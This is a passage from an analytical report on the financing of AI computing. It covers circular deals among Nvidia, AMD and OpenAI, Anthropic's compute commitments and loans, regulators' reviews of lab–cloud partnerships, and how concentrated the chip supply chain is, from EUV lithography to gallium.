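In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in instalments, as OpenAI brought 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems into use. By December the companies still had no final agreement, Fortune (2025) reported, and Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing that there was "no assurance that any investment will be completed on expected terms". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in February 2026 that the $100 billion "was never a commitment", as quoted in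 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Later that month the companies replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) announced in August that, with support from Nvidia, it had secured about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at a campus in Pike County, Ohio. Construction will run through 2032. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that the first 800 megawatts should open in 2028. OpenAI pays only as finished capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*.

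Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and has promised to cover part of the loss if OpenAI abandons its lease at the PORTS-Pike campus. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that this promise, called a backstop, is limited to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. The campus will run only Nvidia systems, and DataCenterNews reports that each generation of systems installed there could bring Nvidia $150 to 200 billion in revenue. The backstop costs Nvidia little unless OpenAI leaves, whereas the original plan would have required $100 billion in cash.

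### AMD's warrant, traced

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, or gives it shares, and the customer then buys the supplier's products. OpenAI's deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, is a good example because its terms are public.

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million new AMD shares for one cent each. According to AMD's filing with the US securities regulator, OpenAI can buy the first batch of shares after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of chips. OpenAI scheduled that delivery to begin in the second half of 2026. It can buy all the shares only if it or its cloud partners buy the full 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

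RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that AMD had 1.62 billion shares worth $267 billion in total at the time, or about $165 each. The full warrant was therefore worth

160 million × $165 = $26 billion at the price when the deal was signed

160 million × $600 = $96 billion at the final target

Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware for a gigawatt of capacity costs $30 billion, so the hardware for six gigawatts would cost about $180 billion, though some of that would go to suppliers other than AMD. The shares OpenAI could get under the warrant would be worth roughly 15 per cent of the hardware cost at the old share price, and more than half if it held all of them at $600 a share. OpenAI could sell the shares, or borrow against them, to pay for chips.

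AMD pays for this by issuing shares, so it spends no cash. Its existing shareholders end up owning about 91 per cent of the company, but they still gain if OpenAI's order raises AMD's value by enough to outweigh the dilution. The order is itself a reason for the share price to rise, and a higher price reduces the order's net cost to OpenAI. If the price stays low, OpenAI receives fewer shares, and they offset less of the bill.

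### When a supplier's money inflates demand

Suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft manufacturers help airlines buy aircraft. A supplier knows what its product is worth second-hand and may accept a risk that a bank would refuse. Such financing is ordinary vendor finance as long as the buyer can repay it with income from its own customers.

Suppose that a chip maker puts $10 billion into a lab that has no other money, and the lab spends it all on the maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but all it has received for the chips is a stake in the lab. Investors would be wrong to take those sales as proof that people want AI, because the chip maker funded them itself. If the lab then fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and its customer. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to young network operators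 in the late 1990s and were badly hurt when those operators collapsed.

Accounting rules remove some of the distortion from reported revenue, but no similar rules apply to the number of gigawatts companies announce in press releases. An American company that gives shares to a customer generally has to deduct their value from the revenue it reports on the sale, so AMD's warrant should reduce its reported sales.

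OpenAI falls somewhere between the two cases. You and Bye put its revenue at over $40 billion, so customers could cover most of a $50 billion computing bill, though OpenAI also has salaries and other costs, and it was earning less earlier in the year. Suppliers fill some of the gap. Nvidia contributed $30 billion to a funding round, and Longport's *Rumors come true?* reports that OpenAI planned to spend most of the money from that round on Nvidia hardware. Real customers therefore account for most of the demand, but how fast OpenAI expands depends on investors, including some that sell it chips.

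Nvidia depends on OpenAI in return, even though OpenAI seldom buys from it directly. Nvidia's annual report mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from its cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks this is almost certainly OpenAI.

### How much has OpenAI promised?

In a note on OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, PitchBook (2026) counts more than $1.15 trillion in infrastructure commitments from OpenAI to seven suppliers. OpenAI's revenue at the time was about $2 billion a month, and PitchBook warns that OpenAI cannot reduce these commitments if its revenue falls.

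That total probably overstates what OpenAI must pay. The Oracle and Azure commitments, $38 billion for Amazon's cloud over seven years and $22.4 billion for CoreWeave's through 2029 add up to about $610 billion. The other $540 billion or so is for chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. In October 2025, Broadcom and OpenAI announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design, but they had signed only a term sheet, an outline of a deal, for the complete racks. The total may also count some hardware twice, because a cloud company may buy the chips that OpenAI has promised to use and recover the cost through the rent it charges OpenAI.

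Some of the commitments have proved flexible. Nvidia's 10-gigawatt plan shrank within five months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of $1.4 trillion in late 2025, but by February 2026 OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. In November 2026, after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won in the American elections, OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its capacity plans for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

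Even under the smaller figure of $600 billion, OpenAI has to spend an average of nearly $140 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, assuming the total includes the $50 billion for 2026. Its payments to Oracle alone would exceed its current revenue.

### Whose balance sheets carry the buildout

The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to raise their combined capital expenditure by 106 per cent to $957 billion in 2026, and by about 60 per cent to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. They build for themselves and for many customers, but OpenAI's $50 billion is still small compared with what the companies that provide its data centres are spending.

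Spending on this scale uses up cash well before it reduces profits. A company pays for its chips upfront but records the cost over several years as depreciation. Oracle's depreciation was $7.62 billion in fiscal 2026, about a seventh of its capital expenditure, and it will keep rising as new sites open.

The rating agency S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't project a recovery until 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). It generally assumes that revenue will accelerate in 2028 while capital expenditure grows more slowly. The companies are covering the gap with debt, new shares and leases. Some also use special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies that borrow to build a data centre and then rent it to them. These arrangements make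 it harder to tell how much a company owes, because a long lease or a guarantee can commit it to payments much as a loan would.

The financial burden is heaviest for Oracle. It expects total revenue of $90 billion in fiscal 2027 and is counting on OpenAI for $60 billion a year, whereas Alphabet and Microsoft have other very profitable businesses. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Oracle had borrowed money and built data centres before OpenAI had raised the money to pay it.

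If OpenAI couldn't pay Oracle, the size of Oracle's loss would depend on the reason. The FTC study quotes a cloud company's internal view that its risk was limited because it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself. That would probably have been true in 2026, when chips were scarce. It would be much less true if OpenAI ran short of money because demand for AI had fallen everywhere, since every cloud company would then have spare chips.

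This financing changes the second step of the argument about compute and power, which is that almost no one can raise the money needed. OpenAI didn't raise most of it either. It persuaded companies with better credit that it would be able to pay the rent, which few other labs could have done. But if OpenAI fails, the owners will keep the sites and choose the next tenant.

### What competition authorities have done

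The FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents in January 2024 and published its staff's findings a year later. The staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the labs had to spend a large part of their investors' money on those investors' cloud services, which they called "circular spending". This arrangement reduced the cloud companies' potential losses.

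Some of the other terms gave the cloud companies influence that their shareholdings alone would not have. At least one lab could not release a model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. One cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue, and one planned to train its own models on a partner's output. Another saw its partnership as temporary, until it had a competitive model of its own. The study does not identify the company in each case.

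The staff thought such partnerships could make it costly for labs to change suppliers and leave other developers short of computing power and engineers. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in its press release that the partnerships "can create lock-in". The study does not show that any of this had happened. It covers three deals, uses company documents only up to September 2024, and makes no finding about whether anyone broke the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) dissented in part and stressed what AI could do for innovation and growth. Ferguson became the FTC's chair three days later.

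Regulators have continued to scrutinise these partnerships, as the law firm Troutman (2025) described in August 2025, but Microsoft and OpenAI ended their exclusivity through negotiation. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review their partnership as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should come under the stricter rules of its Digital Markets Act. That investigation concerns the cloud providers' hold over their customers in general. This approach may suit AI partnerships better than merger law does, because a computing contract can bind a lab for years without giving anyone control of it.

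## Anthropic's compute contracts and who finances them

In early 2026 Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. Paying Claude users ran into usage limits and outages, Axios reported, and when Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

An AI lab has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows what that capacity will earn. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may go bankrupt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was "no hedge on earth" against ordering too much, and he accepted the risk of a shortage instead. In December 2025 he explained that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay its bills if demand fell short, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).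 Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and the company ran short of chips.

### What the shortage cost

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. For most of that time, compute spending was falling relative to revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026) puts the compute bill at roughly double Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 55 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026. Only about a quarter of the bill in the first half of 2026, $2.4 billion, was for serving customers. That part had risen 135 per cent in a year, while revenue had risen 1,300 per cent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear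 it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026). Much of the rest went on developing future models.

The trend reversed in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing of 2 November. About half of the quarter's compute bill, $5.0 billion, was for capacity on short-term contracts, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts.

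Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change to short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent, mainly because of the short-term compute. On third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, that drop is worth nearly $700 million, a rough measure of what Anthropic paid that quarter for having ordered too little compute earlier. This is still small compared with what a large order would cost if demand fell short.

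### A $34.5 billion loan, step by step

Long-term capacity is cheaper, but someone has to pay for the chips and buildings upfront. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan, most of it for Google's accelerators, called TPUs. Broadcom, which works with Google on the chips, profits when more of them are deployed.

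The loan for the TPUs works as follows.

1. Anthropic commits to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company created for this deal alone, borrows $34.5 billion on the strength of the lease. The lenders are funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, with Blackstone and several global banks.
3. AI XPV Platform buys the racks of chips and owns them. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. They expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.
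4. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

The lenders fall into three groups, which take different risks.

| Group | Amount | Interest rate | Place in the queue | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasuries | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
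| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Anthropic defaulted while it still owed the full amount and the racks sold for $15 billion, all of that money would go to the A1 and A2 lenders, who are owed $30 billion. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15 billion, and the B lenders would recover nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion. Broadcom's liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

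The difference between the A2 and B rates gives an idea of what the backstop is worth.

(8.5% − 5.75%) × $24 billion = $660 million a year

Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap as an upper bound because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders and would accept a lower rate for that reason alone. The $660 million excludes any benefit to the A1 lenders and will shrink as Anthropic repays the debt.

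That is a modest saving. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years takes $6.9 billion a year before interest, so Anthropic could probably have paid the higher rate, but it might not have found enough lenders. Investors put up $4.5 billion at 8.5 per cent without Broadcom's backstop, and nobody knows whether they would have lent another $30 billion on similar terms. If not, the backstop was worth far more than the interest it saved, because Anthropic would have gone without most of the chips if Broadcom had not provided it.

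### Five data centres and Google's promise

Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for the TPUs, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a neocloud, will rent the sites from them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. The debt averages $10.6 million per megawatt, about three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate of what a typical building costs, including land and electrical and cooling equipment.

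Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, a 378-megawatt site developed by TeraWulf, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward repaying the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Its promise takes effect only when each lease begins, so until a building is finished, the lenders rely on TeraWulf to complete it. They charge 7.75 per cent, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders charge for the chips. Epoch AI suggests they are pricing in construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

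### Nine hundred billion dollars of promises

In its November filings, Anthropic put its total purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion and then, eight days later, at $900.9 billion. Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. Earlier press reports gave lower totals, between $518 billion and $750 billion, partly because they covered fewer contracts. The largest commitments are to companies with several other interests in Anthropic.

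| Supplier | What Anthropic has promised | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Shareholder, distributor and competitor; supports the data centre leases |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Shareholder, distributor and competitor |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Shareholder, distributor and competitor |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Shareholder; backs most of the TPU debt |
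| SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | Competitor |
| AMD | More than $20 billion expected | Shareholder |

Sean (2026) gives the minimums for the three cloud companies in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and stresses that Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the capacity is delivered. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports the Broadcom and AMD figures, which come from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel the leases unless the other defaults.

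About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion may never fall due, because it belongs to contracts that can still be terminated or that start only if the supplier finds the financing, buildings or permits. Cape Fear Advisors gives two cloud companies as examples. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and Lambda will lose $34.9 billion of its contract if it cannot secure a lease on its facility.

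The payments also stretch over nearly two decades. Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic expects $70.7 billion to fall due in the 12 months from October 2026, a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If Anthropic keeps spending 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, its revenue will have to triple to about $200 billion a year to support those payments, or somewhat less if some of the conditional contracts lapse.

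Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion in signed contracts for services it had not yet delivered, Kahn reports, and it has been offering discounts to companies that commit to a fixed minimum over several years.

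Anthropic's revenue growth may already be slowing. Quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. Cape Fear Advisors project revenue of $81.7 billion over the following four quarters if growth slows, and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. If growth slows, the $70.7 billion due that year would take 87% of revenue, leaving too little for salaries and other expenses. If growth keeps pace, Anthropic would probably be short of compute again.

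### Colossus on 90 days' notice

Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX, from May 2026, gave it the use of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. By November it had two agreements, which together will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. That is about $37 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter.

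Either side can end these agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that run to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic could therefore lose the first block of capacity by early April and the second by the end of May. SpaceX has its own AI lab that could use the chips.

However, SpaceX would have to give up a great deal of money. One unnamed customer accounted for $5.0 billion, or 34.5 per cent, of its third-quarter revenue. Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic, though neither company has confirmed it. Anthropic's short-term compute also cost $5.0 billion that quarter.

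Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to give up the SpaceX capacity before any other, because it is expensive and Anthropic has said it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. They worry that the contracts could end before the replacement capacity arrives, since much of it depends on other companies' borrowing.

This is less alarming for 2027 by their own figures, because only $4.3 billion of the conditional $213.8 billion falls due by September of that year. In the same period Anthropic expects to pay about $45.8 billion under firmer long-term contracts, more than twice the annual rate it was paying for long-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. If the suppliers deliver on time, that increase alone will more than make up for what Anthropic was renting at short notice that quarter, though not for the full $37 billion a year.

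### The share sale

In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion, partly to expand its compute (Anthropic, 2026). In November it sold shares to the public for the first time. It priced them at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares began trading on 19 November at 34 per cent above the IPO price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

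The public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. At the same time, Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). The company received $117.6 billion in total before fees, about 1.7 times the amount due under its compute commitments in the following 12 months.

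All seven private buyers make chips or rent out computing capacity, so part of their money will probably return to them as revenue. OpenAI's deals involve the same circular financing. But the seven buyers' $26 billion is only 22 per cent of what Anthropic received. Most of the rest came from investors that have nothing to sell Anthropic, so the sale is better evidence of outside confidence than a supplier's investment would be.

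The seven companies also gained no formal control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Class N shares they bought carry no votes except where the law requires them. A company organised by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. Any influence the suppliers have over Anthropic must therefore come from their contracts.

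### Reserving capacity or depending on suppliers

Anthropic told investors that it needed the commitments because computing power was becoming the main constraint on AI, and that future growth would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". If that is right, the contracts both secure Anthropic's own supply and reduce what other labs can rent. A lab that arrives late has to pay short-term prices, and Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of how much higher those are.

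Reserving compute can hurt only competitors that also rent it. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX develop their own models and own the data centres, so the contracts pay these competitors rather than shut them out. The most exposed labs are OpenAI and smaller companies that rent, and OpenAI has large reservations of its own. About half of the $900.9 billion falls after 2030, when suppliers could have built much more capacity. The reservations that could hurt a competitor in 2027 or 2028 are a much smaller part of the total.

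The contracts can also be read as tying Anthropic to companies whose interests differ from its own. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors at the same time, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Amazon had invested $8 billion by early 2026. In April it promised up to $25 billion more, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud.

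No supplier accounts for as much as a fifth of Anthropic's orders, but Google's cloud contract and the Broadcom leases, which are presumably also for TPUs, together come to over $280 billion, or nearly a third of the total. Google also supports the rent on the five data centres and, at Lake Mariner, could take over the lease if Fluidstack failed. A disagreement with Google could therefore affect Anthropic's cloud capacity, its leased chips and the buildings that house them.

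Anthropic has been trying to rely less on the cloud companies by leasing chips directly and putting them in dedicated data centres. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that it also plans to set up its own data centres. It secures the space and electricity early and chooses the chips once it knows what it needs. This gives it some bargaining power over the chip makers, because it can get chips for a site from whichever of them offers the best terms.

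Long contracts restrict the supplier too. Broadcom cannot withdraw its leases to serve a better customer, and Google could lose $121.3 billion of guaranteed sales if it fails to deliver. Anthropic is most vulnerable where it has no long contract, as with SpaceX, or when it needs more than it ordered. On balance, the commitments protect Anthropic from its suppliers in the near term, but it must pay a fixed bill even if its customers leave.

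### Nervous lenders

In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from the TPU and data centre loans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Investors had lent nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its revenue was small, and that revenue had since multiplied. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone called the TPU loan the first in a series that would finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs by the end of 2028.

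*The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reported in mid-October that fear and exasperation were growing among the lenders who finance AI. Ten days later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, and he predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. Musk is not a neutral observer, since SpaceX competes with neoclouds to rent out computing capacity. But Anthropic added a similar warning to its November filing. It told investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips and build, and that they might deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all if that financing became scarce or expensive.

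These reports conflict less with Epoch AI's evidence than they first appear to. Broadcom or Google at least partly backed all but $4.5 billion of the $49.7 billion that investors lent in the two sets of loans. Investors were willing to finance Anthropic's chips when a much older and richer company shared the risk, and they could still refuse to lend to a neocloud without such a backer.

At the first loan's amount per gigawatt, the 20 gigawatts in the planned expansion would need up to $690 billion of debt. Broadcom's promises would grow to as much as $580 billion if it covered the same proportion. Broadcom probably couldn't promise that much, so lenders would have to accept more of the risk. They may accept it if Anthropic pays its rent reliably for a year or two, but in late 2026 it had barely begun to pay.

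The share sale showed that a lab as successful as Anthropic could still raise money in November. Its weaker suppliers have to borrow, however, so tight credit could reduce the capacity available to Anthropic even while it has plenty of cash. Anthropic could lend them money or pay them in advance, as large customers in other industries sometimes do. Otherwise it would have to rent again at short notice from SpaceX or another company with spare chips, at prices like those that contributed to its third-quarter loss.

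## The supply chain behind an Nvidia accelerator

Labs and cloud companies can buy accelerators only as fast as the chip industry makes them. Nvidia designs its chips but leaves the manufacturing to other companies, and at several steps it has only one to three suppliers to choose from. If compute brings power because it is scarce, some of these suppliers should have more power than the labs do.

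### From design to rack

An accelerator starts as code that describes what the circuit should do. Design software turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors and checks that a particular factory can manufacture it. Piyush Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that three firms hold 74 per cent of the market for this software. Chip designers rarely switch, because the software has to match the factory's rules and a mistake may not show up until the first chips come back months later.

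The factory, or fab, builds many copies of the chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it from a mask, which works like a stencil. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel says a wafer of the 3-nanometre generation that Nvidia now uses needs about 70 masks. About 20 of them need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that use it.

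An EUV machine hits tiny droplets of tin with a laser, three times each, to make the tin give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus the light while the wafer and the mask move in opposite directions, accelerating at about 9 g. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres. The machine costs $300 million to $400 million. ASML assembles it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes and puts it back together. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to manufacture many.

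Samsung and Intel have the machines too, but that isn't enough to replace TSMC. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and TSMC is better than its rivals at producing chips that work. About 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, come from Taiwan.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all HBM. By Patel's figures, one of the newest stacks transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory along the same length of the processor's edge would transfer 0.13 at most. With ordinary memory, the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

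In advanced packaging, the manufacturer mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC does about 90 per cent of this work. Another layer, the substrate, connects the finished package to a circuit board. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then assemble the boards into racks. Assembly is the easiest of these steps to move, because several companies can do it.

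### Concentration on one scale

Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration.

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one participant's share of the market, written as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. For HBM, shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent would produce Akimitsu's figure:

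10,000 × (0.57² + 0.22² + 0.21²) = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would be just as concentrated, which is 2.4 for HBM.

| Market | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
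| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry, and adds that competition law can do little about the rest. An American regulator can block a merger between two cloud companies, but it can't create a second maker of EUV machines or break up Chinese refining.

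The index, however, measures today's shares, not how long a competitor would need to catch up. Packaging scores nearly as high as lithography but is much simpler to expand. It was the main bottleneck for AI chips a few years ago, and the industry has since added a lot of capacity. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it was working with Amkor and SPIL to add more. Nobody can currently expand the supply of ASML's machines by bringing in other companies.

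### Is the market for models really so open?

The low figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Chinese open-weight models account for about 66 per cent of its traffic. OpenRouter has no data on people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, or on companies that buy models from the labs or through a large cloud. It also attracts customers who like to switch between models, so its traffic is bound to be more evenly spread than the market as a whole. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy and a snapshot. His second index, around 490, only counts how many frontier models each developer produced, whether or not anyone used them.

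Revenue gives a very different result. Anthropic was earning about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI over $40 billion. If all other developers together earned another $40 billion, split among many small firms, the index would be about 2,800. It would fall to 1,800 only if they earned about $78 billion. According to Patel, Gemini was earning Google only $5 billion a year at the end of 2025. That figure has probably grown a good deal since, but a total of $78 billion for all other developers still seems unlikely. By revenue, the market for models is probably highly concentrated as well, though less so than packaging or lithography.

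### Gallium

Gallium is a metal used in power electronics and in the lasers that link computers. A manufacturer without gallium can't make the parts that need it, although by the cost-share rule its price should hardly matter to a buyer of accelerators. If gallium made up 0.01 per cent of an accelerator's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would make the accelerator only 0.09 per cent more expensive.

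China has already used this leverage. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. The price outside China rose sharply, but accelerator production kept growing, so the restrictions didn't cause the stoppage that the theory describes.

A long interruption could still do damage, but other countries could replace China's gallium fairly easily. Refineries can recover it while they process aluminium ore. Akimitsu reports that Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product between ore and aluminium, and recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. Companies have announced new projects in six countries since 2023, and none of them needs a new mine. Akimitsu cites an assessment that potential supply is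 five times current production.

The same pattern holds for other minerals. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 per cent of the graphite, and it refines 79 per cent of the cobalt though it has hardly any cobalt ore. Its position therefore depends mostly on refineries, which other governments could pay to build. Akimitsu is more worried about tungsten and rare earths, because their substitutes perform badly and new processing plants would take years to build.

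### What a gigawatt of chips takes

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of accelerators, takes about 55,000 wafers made on the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on the older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 memory wafers. He uses these figures to calculate how many EUV machines a gigawatt requires.

55,000 wafers × 20 EUV exposures = 1.1 million exposures

The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time.

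75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 590,000 exposures a year

Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes the full capacity of about three and a half machines. Together they cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the gigawatt.

Nvidia confirms that its Vera Rubin systems use TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes and advanced packaging, so Patel is right about the kinds of wafer they use. Nvidia doesn't give the quantities, which come only from Patel's research firm.

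Patel estimates that ASML can make about 70 EUV machines a year and will reach 80 in 2027 and only a little over 100 by 2030. He thinks this will be the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. It isn't yet, because chip makers already have 250 to 300 of the machines, and the 30 gigawatts of AI computing that he expects the world to add in 2026 would need only about 105 of them. The rest make chips for phones, computers and other products.

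By 2030 there should be about 700 machines, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Altman has said he wants OpenAI to add a gigawatt a week by then, which would take about 180 machines, or a quarter of the world's total.

### Why high profits bring supply slowly

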